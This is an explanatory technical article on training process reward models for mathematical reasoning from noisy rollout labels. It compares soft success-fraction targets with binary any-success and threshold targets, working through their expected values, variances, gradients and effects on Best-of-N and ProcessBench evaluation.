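# Probabilistic and binary correctness targets for training reward models on noisy automatic labels

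## Reward models and the automatic labels they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns to score the outputs of another model, called the policy. In work on reasoning, the policy is a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its outputs are worked solutions to problems, mostly in mathematics. Researchers use the scores to choose among several finished solutions, to guide a search through partial ones, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to make highly scored outputs more likely. Errors in the scores affect all three uses. As Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), "the resulting system is only as reliable as the reward model itself".

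The reward models behind chat assistants mostly learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two other kinds for reasoning tasks, where an answer can be right or wrong. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution ends in the correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score at the end of every reasoning step.

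Labels for an outcome reward model are easy to produce when the correct answer is already known. A program compares the last line of the solution with that answer and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The label doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong, and solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning still get a 1. A process reward model (PRM) can locate the error, but its training data must contain a label for each step. Ideally, that label records step correctness, meaning whether the step is valid given the problem and the steps before it.

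Lightman and colleagues paid people to write such labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team collected nearly 1.1 million labels, then removed quality-control items and steps that labelers could not finish. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or, if it was ambiguous, neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to label 30 screening problems and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The team continued to include check problems during the work and removed labelers whose quality fell. Human labeling was expensive enough that the team used its largest PRM in place of human labelers for its controlled experiments.

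Harder mathematics makes the work even slower. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in each of several thousand solutions. The annotators hesitated so often that the team gave them reference solutions. Each solution went to three people, then to a fourth and fifth if the three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators could agree. The first three annotators had agreed on fewer than half of the remaining flawed solutions to Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

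### Labeling steps by rollout

The usual substitute for the human labeler is a second language model that finishes the solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for PRMs, based on the idea that a step is good if the correct answer can still be reached from it.

A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, keeps 9 rolls and sells the rest at 3 dollars apiece. How much money does she take in? The answer is 225 dollars. Suppose the policy writes a solution in three steps: 6 × 14 = 84 rolls; 84 − 9 = 76 rolls to sell; 76 × 3 = 228 dollars. The second step is wrong, since 84 − 9 is 75.

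To label the first step, a program hands the problem and that step alone to a labeling model (many papers say "completer") and asks it to continue to a final answer. It does so 8 times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the continuations differ. Each continuation is a rollout. The program reads off the 8 final answers, compares them with 225 and counts the matches. Then it repeats the exercise from the end of step 2 and from the end of step 3. With invented but plausible counts, the labels come out like this:

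| Last step given to the labeling model | Rollouts reaching 225 | Soft target | Any-success rule | Cut at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 14 = 84 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. 84 − 9 = 76 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. 76 × 3 = 228 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The soft target is simply the share of rollouts that succeeded. A hard target turns that share into a verdict of exactly 0 or 1, and the most common way to do so is the any-success rule, which labels a step correct if at least one rollout reached the answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, write the two in matching form. For K rollouts with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and known answer $a^*$,

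$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{any}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The any-success rule is one end of a range of hard targets, which equal 1 when $y^{\text{soft}}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The any-success rule sets $\tau = 0$. At the other end, with 8 rollouts, $\tau = 7/8$ requires all of them to succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, tried every threshold from 1/8 to 7/8 in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

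Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) justify the lenient end in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reasoning that if even one logically sound continuation leads to the right answer, the steps so far cannot contain an error. They set aside false positives, such as the baker's second step. That step is wrong, but it was labeled "correct" because the labeling model redid the subtraction in one rollout and got 75. Under the soft target, the first step has the opposite problem. It is correct, but it scores 0.75 because the labeling model made later mistakes in two rollouts.

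Step 3 is also hard to label because its multiplication is right but the number it starts from is wrong, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the step is valid. Human labeling projects mostly avoid the question by stopping at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues similarly discard every step after the first one labeled 0.

Rollouts cost less than paying doctoral students to label steps, but they still take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues started with about 500,000 problems, took 6 to 8 solutions to each, and ran 8 rollouts from every step. At only five steps per solution, that means at least 120 million completions. Luo and colleagues reduced the number of rollouts by using binary search. Their program runs rollouts from the middle of a solution. If any of them succeeds, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It repeats this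 until it has isolated a single step, so the number of rollouts grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The search relies on the any-success rule, but the same team trained its main reward model on soft targets, so a project can use one kind of target to find errors and the other to train the model. Either way, the method needs a problem with a known, checkable answer, which Luo and colleagues list among its limits.

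### Other numbers between 0 and 1

Besides rollouts, graded labels can come from a language model acting as a judge, which reads the solution and assesses each step without generating continuations. The simplest way to get a graded label is to ask the judge for a score. With one prompt in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), the judge writes a confidence score from 0 to 1 alongside its verdict.

The other way is to look at the probabilities from which the model draws its next token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probability of all tokens that amount to YES at the point where the verdict belongs, does the same for NO, and takes

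$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{q_{\text{YES}}}{q_{\text{YES}} + q_{\text{NO}}},$$

with $q$ for the two sums. A judge that prints only YES or NO gives away one bit of this number, much as the any-success rule keeps one bit of a count of rollouts. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, apply the idea to steps. They place a "+" or a "−" after each one and read off how probable the language model finds the mark, which requires neither human labels nor a known answer. Stated confidence and token probability need not agree for the same judge and the same step, and Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, treats them as competing measurements.

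Graded labels can also come from people. When several annotators label the same item, the common practice is to keep only the majority's verdict, but one can train on the full split instead. If seven of ten annotators accept a step, its soft target is then 0.7. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats training on the split as a problem in voting theory. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), who work with images that many people have classified, note in *Same Target, Different Basins* that such a split reflects how ambiguous the task is, which is different from a teacher model's confidence.

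The meaning of a target of 0.7 depends on its source. From rollouts, it is the fraction that reached the answer. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models each rollout as an independent trial with a fixed probability of success, which this fraction estimates. From a judge, 0.7 is a degree of belief that the step is valid, and it may rest on a single reading. From annotators, it is the share who agree that the step is valid. The three numbers can differ for the same step without any of them being wrong. For example, a valid opening move in a very hard proof might get 0.1 from rollouts because the labeling model seldom finishes the proof, 0.9 from a judge that recognizes the move, and 1.0 from a panel of mathematicians.

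### The loss function

The standard training procedure accepts all of them without complaint. Let $r$ be the reward model's score for a step, between 0 and 1, and $y$ the target. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell(r, y) = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big],$$

summed over steps. With $y = 1$ only the first term survives, and the loss falls toward zero as the score rises toward 1. With $y = 0.75$ both terms pull. The derivative with respect to $r$ is $(r-y)/(r(1-r))$, which vanishes at $r = y$, so the best possible score for the baker's first step is 0.75. A reward model that scores this perfectly valid step at 0.99 incurs a loss of about 1.16, roughly double the minimum of 0.56. Under the any-success rule the same 0.99 would cost almost nothing.

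A soft target of 6/8 gives the same loss as showing the reward model the step eight times, six times with the label 1 and twice with the label 0, and averaging the losses. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove more generally that a hard label drawn at random in proportion to the soft target has the same expected loss as the soft target itself. The soft target therefore summarizes the individual outcomes. The any-success rule replaces this summary with a binary label before training begins, so a step with 1 success in 8 gets the same label as a step with 8 in 8.

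Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy for hard targets but squared error, $(r-y)^2$, for soft ones. Like cross-entropy, squared error is minimized at $r = y$ for a single target. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard targets for convenience, since they could use two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential" and reuse an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

### Two ways to test a reward model

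In Best-of-N, the policy writes N solutions to each test problem, the reward model scores them, and the tester keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems on which the kept solution has the right final answer. A PRM produces one score per step, so the tester must first combine them. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is read as the probability that its step is correct. Wang and colleagues take the lowest score. For comparison, testers usually also report the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer and needs no reward model, and the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, which no selection method can exceed.

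The other test is ProcessBench, the set of 3,400 solutions that Zheng and colleagues had their annotators check. The problems run from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad level. For each solution the model under test must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The score combines the accuracy on flawed solutions, $A_f$, with the accuracy on flawless ones, $A_c$, through their harmonic mean:

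$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_f A_c}{A_f + A_c}.$$

The harmonic mean is low when either $A_c$ or $A_f$ is low. A model that accepts every solution has $A_c = 100\%$ and $A_f = 0$, so its score is 0, while its ordinary average would be 50%.

ProcessBench requires a definite judgment, so a PRM with graded scores needs a threshold at test time, even if it was trained without one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) places the first error at the first step that scores below 0.5. For PRMs that output only scalar scores, Zheng and colleagues choose the threshold that works best on the easiest of the benchmark's four subsets and use it for the other three.

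Best-of-N and ProcessBench can reward different things, because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Annotators found a wrong step in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues had selected for their correct final answers. Best-of-N counts choosing any of these solutions as a success, while ProcessBench penalizes a reward model for accepting one as correct.

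Gadetsky and colleagues note that some papers use the term "process reward model" (PRM) for a model of step correctness and others for a model of the chance of eventual success. Lambert describes PRM labels as marking whether a step is correct, which may differ from whether the policy is on the right path. But a PRM can also learn from rollouts, which record the outcomes of continuing along a path. Researchers disagree about whether the probability of success can stand in for step correctness or mainly reflects the skill of the labeling model. Anyone who trains a reward model on such labels therefore has to decide whether it should learn a probabilistic or a binary target, and what that target measures.

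## What each target estimates

A reward model usually trains on each step once, with one label. Repeating the labeling would produce different rollouts. The baker's second step had 1 success in 8, and another round might well have produced 0 or 2. Over many similar steps this random variation averages out, and the model learns the average label. Soft and hard targets have different averages, even when they come from the same rollouts.

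### Why the average is what the model learns

Let $Y$ be the target for a step, treated as random because the rollouts are random, and let $r$ be the reward model's score. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(r,Y)] = -\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y]\log r + (1-\mathbb{E}[Y])\log(1-r)\,\big].$$

This is the loss for a single fixed target equal to $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, so its minimum lies at $r=\mathbb{E}[Y]$. Squared error has its minimum at the same place, because

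$$\mathbb{E}[(r-Y)^2] = (r-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

and the variance does not depend on $r$.

Both losses are Bregman divergences, a family of losses built from convex functions. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, restate a theorem by Banerjee, Guo and Wang that the conditional mean of the target is the unique minimizer of the expected loss for every member of this family. According to Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, no other losses have this property under mild conditions. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not change the quantity being estimated when they used cross-entropy for hard targets and squared error for soft ones. A loss from outside the family would change it. Absolute error, for example, leads to the median. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025),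 in *Know What You Don't Know*, use a quantile loss to get a cautious lower estimate of the success probability, because an average would be too high for many steps.

The mean is conditional on the information the reward model can extract about the step. If the model cannot distinguish two steps, it gives both the same score, and the best such score is the average of their mean labels.

### The means and variances

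Write $p$ for the success probability, the chance that the labeling model reaches the known answer when it continues from the step. If the $K$ rollouts are independent, the number of successes $S$ follows a binomial distribution. The soft target $S/K$ then has

$$\mathbb{E}[y^{\text{soft}}] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y^{\text{soft}}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

The any-success label is 0 only when all $K$ rollouts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^K$. Its mean is therefore

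$$g(p) = 1-(1-p)^K,$$

and its variance, like that of any label that is either 0 or 1, is $g(p)\,(1-g(p))$. For a hard target that requires at least $m$ successes, the mean is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(S \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j} p^j (1-p)^{K-j}.$$

Setting $m=1$ gives back the any-success rule. With 8 rollouts, the cut at one half in the baker's table corresponds to $m=5$. The means for $K=8$ are:

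| Success probability $p$ | Soft target (standard deviation) | Any-success rule | At least 5 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 (0.05) | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 (0.11) | 0.570 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.000 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 (0.16) | 0.9999 | 0.806 | 0.058 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 (0.08) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.663 |

Each number is the score an ideal reward model would give after training on that target. None of the columns measures step correctness, since the derivation doesn't use whether the step is valid. A model trained on the any-success rule learns the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds, which *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines as pass@k. A score of 0.57 from such a model means eight attempts from this step would include at least one success 57% of the time.

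The meaning of an any-success score therefore depends on the number of rollouts. For a step with $p=0.1$, the ideal score is 0.57 if the labels came from 8 rollouts and 0.81 if they came from 16. *Math-Shepherd* labeled its training data with 8 rollouts per step, while *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* uses a dataset with 16. In contrast, the mean of the soft target is $p$ for any number of rollouts $K$.

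Raising the threshold mainly moves the range of $p$ where the label can separate steps. The tail probability climbs fastest at $p=(m-1)/(K-1)$, which is 0 for the any-success rule, 0.57 for at least 5 of 8, and 1 if all 8 must succeed. In the table, requiring 5 successes separates 0.3 from 0.7 very well but gives 0.02 and 0.1 nearly the same label. Zhang and colleagues moved this range when they swept the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8.

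### What more rollouts do

As $K$ grows, the soft target gets closer to $p$. Its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of $K$, so four times as many rollouts halve it. The any-success label instead settles at 1 for every step with $p$ above 0, because the chance that all $K$ rollouts fail, $(1-p)^K$, goes to zero. *I-SDPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper that uses this quantity for another purpose, gives the chance that 16 attempts all fail as about 0.185 at $p=0.1$, 0.028 at 0.2 and 0.0033 at 0.3. A step has at least a 95% chance of being labelled 1 after 9 rollouts if $p=0.3$, after 29 if $p=0.1$ and after 149 if $p=0.02$.

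This is a problem because wrong steps often have a success probability above zero. The labeling model can notice a mistake and repair it, as it did once from the baker's second step. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with a rollout score above zero were incorrect. In principle the problem affects nearly all wrong steps, because a language model that samples from its full range of tokens gives every continuation a nonzero probability, including the one that corrects the error.

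A small calculation shows how more sampling can make the label worse. Suppose that 80% of steps are valid and that the labeling model succeeds half of the time from each of them. Suppose also that it repairs a wrong step in 1 attempt out of 20. The share of any-success labels that agree with step correctness is then

$$0.8\,(1-0.5^K) + 0.2 \times 0.95^K.$$

The first term grows with $K$, because fewer valid steps go without a success. The second shrinks, because more of the wrong steps reach one by chance. Agreement is 59% with a single rollout and peaks at 93.5% with 6, then falls to 93.0% with 8, 88.8% with 16 and 80.8% with 64. In the limit it is 80%, the same as marking every step correct without running any rollouts. These numbers are invented, but *Math-Shepherd* reports a similar pattern, with label accuracy dropping beyond 4 rollouts.

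If $p$ is above zero, the labeling model is nearly certain to reach any fixed number of successes, such as 5, given enough attempts. Requiring more successes therefore eventually gives the same labels as requiring one. If a label instead requires more than half of the rollouts to succeed, adding rollouts makes it a more reliable indicator of whether $p$ exceeds one half, just as adding rollouts makes the any-success rule a more reliable indicator of whether $p$ exceeds zero. How much either fact indicates about the validity of a step depends on the labeling model, and extra rollouts cannot change that.

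Lucky successes can be seen in real data. *Training Data Efficiency* compares two equal-sized subsets of a collection of solutions to visual reasoning problems. The any-success rule labeled similar shares of steps as wrong, 12.6% in the first subset and 11.0% in the second, but the mean share of successful rollouts was 0.60 in the first and 0.72 in the second. The model trained on the second subset was better at detecting errors. The team attributes this to steps in the first subset that were labeled correct because of very few successful rollouts, and treats them as wrong steps mislabeled as correct. However, the team chose the second subset for solutions that contain both correct and incorrect steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mislabeling.

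### Thresholds matter, fractions do not

It is tempting to describe the choice as one between fractional and binary labels. But a soft target of 6/8 has the same loss as eight separate binary labels, and the same holds for the gradients. A reward model computes a number $z$, the logit, and turns it into a score through $r = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is simply

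$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = r - y.$$

Now replace the single soft target with the $K$ separate outcomes $b_1,\dots,b_K$, each 0 or 1, and average their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r-b_k) = r - \frac{S}{K}.$$

This is the gradient for the soft target. (For squared error, the two losses differ by a constant, which leaves the gradient unchanged.) With one rollout per step ($K=1$), the soft target and the any-success label are the same number. The labels are then purely binary, but the reward model still learns $p$. The two targets differ only when the any-success rule combines several outcomes into one label.

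Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object to training on the share for a different reason. The share is a noisy estimate from a few rollouts, they argue, and cross-entropy treats it as if it were the true success probability, so the model may overfit the noise. They would keep the labels in the form of counts. The noise is real, but the contrast with counts is weaker than it sounds. Under the binomial model, the negative log-likelihood of observing $S$ successes is

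$$-\log \Pr(S) = K\,\ell\!\left(r, \tfrac{S}{K}\right) - \log\binom{K}{S},$$

and the last term does not depend on the score. When every step has the same number of rollouts, minimizing cross-entropy on the share is therefore the same as fitting the counts by maximum likelihood. A large model could memorize the luck of each training step, but it could do so from separate outcomes as well. What the share does lose is the number of rollouts behind it, since 1 of 2 and 8 of 16 both become 0.5. Li and colleagues' own remedy, a Beta-Binomial loss, goes further and also makes the model state how reliable its estimate is.

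### Do the two targets rank steps alike?

Selecting the best of several candidates requires only that better ones score higher. As Park and colleagues point out, any monotonic transformation of the success probability keeps the order and changes only the calibration. The any-success mean is such a transformation. Its slope is

$$g'(p) = K(1-p)^{K-1},$$

which is positive for every $p$ below 1. *RSPO* (2025) derives the same expression as the weight that a successful answer receives when one trains a policy to maximize pass@k. With unlimited data, and with a reward model that can tell all steps apart, soft and any-success targets therefore put steps in the same order.

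That guarantee covers single steps. Best-of-N compares whole solutions, so it also depends on how the tester combines the step scores. Suppose one solution has two steps, each with success probability 0.5, and another has steps with probabilities 0.95 and 0.3. Multiplying the soft scores gives 0.25 and 0.285, so the second solution ranks higher. With $K=8$, the any-success scores are 0.996 and 0.996 for the first solution, and 1.000 and 0.942 for the second. Their products are 0.992 and 0.942, so the first solution ranks higher. Averaging the step scores, as Li and colleagues do with a standard PRM, reverses the order in the same way. Taking the lowest step score, as *Math-Shepherd* does, avoids this problem because the lowest score remains the lowest under any monotonic transformation.

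The order can also change when the reward model cannot distinguish between steps. If every step in one group of similar-looking steps has $p=0.4$, while in another such group half have 0.95 and half have 0.02, the soft target gives the groups scores of 0.40 and 0.485, but the any-success target gives them 0.98 and 0.57. *Prompt Interference* describes a closely related effect in policy training. For a single prompt, improving the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts and improving the chance of success on a single attempt move the policy in the same direction, but the two can conflict when averaged over many prompts.

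The better order depends on how many attempts will be made from the chosen step. Someone making one attempt wants the higher average $p$, while someone planning eight, as in a search, has reason to prefer the first group.

### What finite data changes

Because real training sets are finite, the size of the any-success mean's slope matters more than its sign. With 8 rollouts, the slope is 6.9 at $p=0.02$, 0.66 at 0.3 and 0.0017 at 0.7. It falls below 1 at about $p=0.26$, so the any-success rule widens the differences between steps below that point and narrows them above it.

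Any-success scores are too close together to recover $p$ reliably in practice, although solving $g(p)$ for $p$ would undo the squeezing in principle. Scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to success probabilities of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.68, so a reward model would have to be accurate to the fourth decimal place to preserve the difference between a mediocre step and a fairly good one. Labels of 0 are also so rare for good steps that the training data provides almost no basis for learning that accuracy. A step with $p=0.7$ gets the label 0 about once in 15,000 labelings, and one with $p=0.95$ about once in 25 billion.

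Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity, shows how much the verdict throws away. Dividing the information about $p$ in the any-success label by that in the full count gives

$$\frac{K p (1-p)^{K-1}}{1-(1-p)^K}.$$

This is the probability that exactly one rollout succeeded, given that at least one did. This makes sense because a positive label loses no information if the count must be one. With $K=8$, the label keeps 93% of the information at $p=0.02$, 67% at 0.1, 21% at 0.3 and about 0.1% at 0.7. The any-success rule therefore loses little information on very hard steps but nearly all of it on easy ones.

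Most steps in rollout datasets seem easy. Across the 3.17 million steps that *Training Data Efficiency* starts from, the mean share of successes was 0.857, and the any-success rule labeled 3.57% of steps as wrong. Only 7.67% of the solutions contained both labels. In the remaining 92%, every step had the same label, regardless of how much the share of successes varied between steps.

The soft target keeps those differences but adds sampling noise. With 8 rollouts, the soft label for a step with $p=0.7$ has a standard deviation of 0.16, so values of 0.5 and 0.875 are both unsurprising. The any-success label for the same step is practically always 1, so it has almost no noise but also gives almost no information. For hard steps, the soft target has the lower variance. At $p=0.1$, its variance is 0.011, compared with 0.245 for the any-success label. The two variances are equal near $p=0.36$.

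*MM-PRM* (2025) prefers soft targets partly because they "enable smoother learning dynamics". Going by the variances, they should make learning smoother on steps where the labeling model usually fails and less smooth on steps where it usually succeeds. The paper's other reason is that a sound step may have a low share because the problem is hard or ambiguous, and a threshold would misrepresent it. But a soft target also passes that low value on to the reward model.

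### Do targets near one half teach less?

A common defense of soft targets is that they reduce the influence of uncertain labels on training. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) train a PRM with cross-entropy on the share of successes. They write that estimates near 0 or 1 provide strong supervision, while those near 0.5 "naturally contribute weaker gradients" and so regularize training.

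The gradient on the logit is $r-y$, the prediction minus the target, so a target of 0.5 does not necessarily give a small gradient. If the model currently scores a step at 0.9, a target of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.4, and training lowers the score toward 0.5. That gradient is four times the size of the gradient for a target of 1.

The claim holds early in training if the model's scores start near 0.5, because targets near 0.5 then have almost no gradient and targets near 0 or 1 have a large one. The gradient for a target of 0.5 also can never exceed 0.5 in size, while the gradient for a target of 0 or 1 can approach 1. But on data like the visual reasoning collection, where the mean share is 0.857, a model soon learns to score a typical step at about that level. At that score, a target of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.36 in size and a target of 1 has one of 0.14, so the uncertain step's gradient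 is more than twice as large.

The claim also fails near the end of training, because the same error in logits gets a much stronger correction when the target is near the middle of the range. When a prediction's logit is one unit above its target's, a target of 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.73 and a gradient of 0.23, while a target of 0.95 gives a prediction of 0.98 and a gradient of 0.03.

*Training Data Efficiency* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Ma and colleagues. It analyzes binary labels that are 1 with probability $q$ and shows that, for an ideally trained model, the mean squared gradient is proportional to $q(1-q)$. This is largest at $q=1/2$, where the paper calls training steps the most informative. The gradients there average to zero, so each one is a fluctuation around a score that is already right. But $q(1-q)$ is also the Fisher information about the logit, which supports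 the paper's reading, because a label with $q$ near $1/2$ constrains the logit more than one with $q$ near 0 or 1.

Making uncertain steps count for less requires multiplying their loss by a smaller weight, which reduces the pull toward the target without changing the target. Ma and colleagues' data offer little reason to do this, because their mid-range targets are about as precise as the extreme ones. Their method samples more when the outcome is unclear, using about 20 rollouts on steps with a share between 0.4 and 0.6 and about 7 on those below 0.2 or above 0.8. The standard error is therefore about 0.11 for both a step with $p=0.5$ and one with $p=0.1$. If they trained on every rollout as a separate outcome, the mid-range steps would get nearly three times the weight of the extreme ones.

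## Does a success probability measure correctness or the ability of the labeling model?

Soft and hard rollout targets are both functions of the success probability $p$, and $p$ depends on which model finishes the solution. From the baker's first step, 6 × 14 = 84, the labeling model failed in two of 8 rollouts. A stronger one might have failed in none and a weaker one in six, and the multiplication would have been right either way. Some researchers conclude that rollouts measure the wrong thing. Their argument has four premises:

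1. Whether a step is correct does not depend on who continues from it.
2. The success probability does depend on who continues.
3. A soft target below 1 on a valid step therefore reflects the labeling model's weakness, not a flaw in the step.
4. A reward model trained on such targets learns that weakness.

Zhang and colleagues made this argument in 2025. They reserve the term PRM for a model that judges the current step, and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. In reinforcement learning, the value of a position is the reward expected from there on. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is $p$. Zhang and colleagues say that correctness should be deterministic, so soft targets add noise. They also say that giving many fully correct steps a label below 1 makes it harder to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Xie and colleagues state the first premise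 most directly, calling step correctness "an intrinsic property of the reasoning trajectory".

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true under the usual definition. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. The paper assigns correctness to the whole partial solution because later steps inherit any error, so a partial solution that contains an error stays wrong however it continues.

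The success probability can move in both directions. Write $V_t$ for the success probability after step $t$. If the labeling model itself writes the next step, then

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}],$$

because the chance of success now is the average of the chances after each possible next step. Individual steps still raise or lower it. In a flawless solution it starts at the labeling model's success rate on the problem and ends at 1, although every step along the way is equally valid. It can also recover from an error. If the baker's solution continued with "wait, 84 − 9 is 75", $p$ would return to nearly 1, while the partial solution would still contain a wrong step.

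In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second premise. They ran 8 rollouts from each step of the ProcessBench solutions with four labeling models, applied the any-success rule, and compared the first step labeled 0 with the first error human annotators found. Each labeling model also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning. Labels that put the error too early clustered on problems the labeling model seldom solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that put the error too late clustered on problems it usually solved, which the team attributes to the model repairing errors. The Llama model's late labels were spread more evenly.

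A more able labeling model therefore doesn't necessarily give better labels. Xie and colleagues compared any-success labels from seven labeling models with human labels from PRM800K and found accuracies between 61.0% and 66.5%. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters tied with one of 7 billion for the highest accuracy, and a general-purpose model with 32 billion reached 63.1%. *Math-Shepherd* reports that larger labeling models give better labels, but its test used only 160 steps from grade-school problems. With 4 rollouts, its 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models were 85% and 86% accurate, a difference of one or two steps.

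The third premise goes too far, because a valid step can have a low success probability for reasons unrelated to the labeling model. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The numbers 1, 1, 3 and 8 make 24 when multiplied together. The step 1 + 1 = 2 is valid, but it leaves 2, 3 and 8, which cannot make 24. If the player can't take steps back, the success probability is 0 for every labeling model, including a perfect one. More often, a low $p$ reflects a combination of the labeling model's weakness, the difficulty of the problem and the merits of the chosen approach. Counts from a single labeling model cannot separate these factors.

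This also changes how to read the fourth premise. If one labeling model produced all the labels, its ability is the same throughout the dataset, but the difficulty of the rest of the problem for that model varies between steps. The reward model learns this difficulty, along with any information the labels contain about validity.

### Four cases

The two quantities differ most clearly in four kinds of step. The success probabilities below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them for 8 rollouts.

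| Step | Correct? | Success probability (mean soft target) | Mean any-success label | Mean label if 5 of 8 must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step in a very hard problem | Yes | 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.000 |
| Wrong step that a strong model repairs | No | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| True but useless step | Yes | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.594 |
| Last step of a flawed solution with the right answer | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

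All three targets give the two wrong steps higher scores than the two valid ones. A different threshold would not change that order, because the mean label rises with $p$ at any threshold.

Lightman and colleagues show a trigonometry problem that GPT-4, the model that generated their solutions, solved only 0.1% of the time. If a labeling model had the same success rate after a valid opening step, all 8 rollouts would fail 99.2% of the time, making both the soft target and the any-success label 0. Their PRM, trained on human labels, still picked out a valid solution from 1,860 attempts. The example shows that a reward model can recognize valid reasoning that the generator rarely produces, but because they chose it by hand, it doesn't show how often this happens.

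In an example from Xie and colleagues, a solution treats 481 as a prime number, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on any-success labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100. The score might have been high because labeling models often corrected such errors, or because the PRM couldn't factor 481. The team then relabeled the training data, no longer counting rollouts that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step. A PRM trained on the new labels gave the same step 42.6, which supports the first explanation.

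Their example of the opposite error is less convincing. The same any-success PRM scored a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 into 23 at only 40.3. Xie and colleagues attribute the low score to failed rollouts, but 8 rollouts in a row are very unlikely to fail on such an easy problem. An ordinary prediction error by the PRM is at least as likely an explanation.

A step that only restates the question is correct but doesn't advance the solution. Lightman and colleagues labeled such steps "neutral". Counting them as positive or negative made little difference when the PRM chose among finished solutions. With the product of step scores, accuracy was 78.2% when neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% when they counted as negative. With the minimum step score, it was 77.6% and 77.8%. Neutral steps mattered more when people were building solutions one step at a time, because in the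 first phase of data collection, solutions often got stuck in long runs of them.

The success probability doesn't single out useless steps either, because restating the question leaves $p$ where it was. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) therefore uses the change in success probability,

$$A = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}},$$

as the reward for a step. The restatement in the table gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The valid step in the hard problem gets a small positive reward if it raised $p$ from, say, 0.02 to 0.1. The probabilities come from a "prover", a model that may differ from the policy in training, so the dependence on a model becomes a design choice. The paper warns against very weak provers, which fail from almost everywhere and so give changes near zero. A prover that succeeds from almost everywhere would have the same problem.

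Suppose the baker's solution reads 6 × 14 = 94, then 94 − 9 = 75, then 75 × 3 = 225. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. Once the solution has stated 225, the success probability is 1 for every labeling model, regardless of its ability. Even a perfect estimate of $p$ would not reveal the errors.

### When success is the intended target

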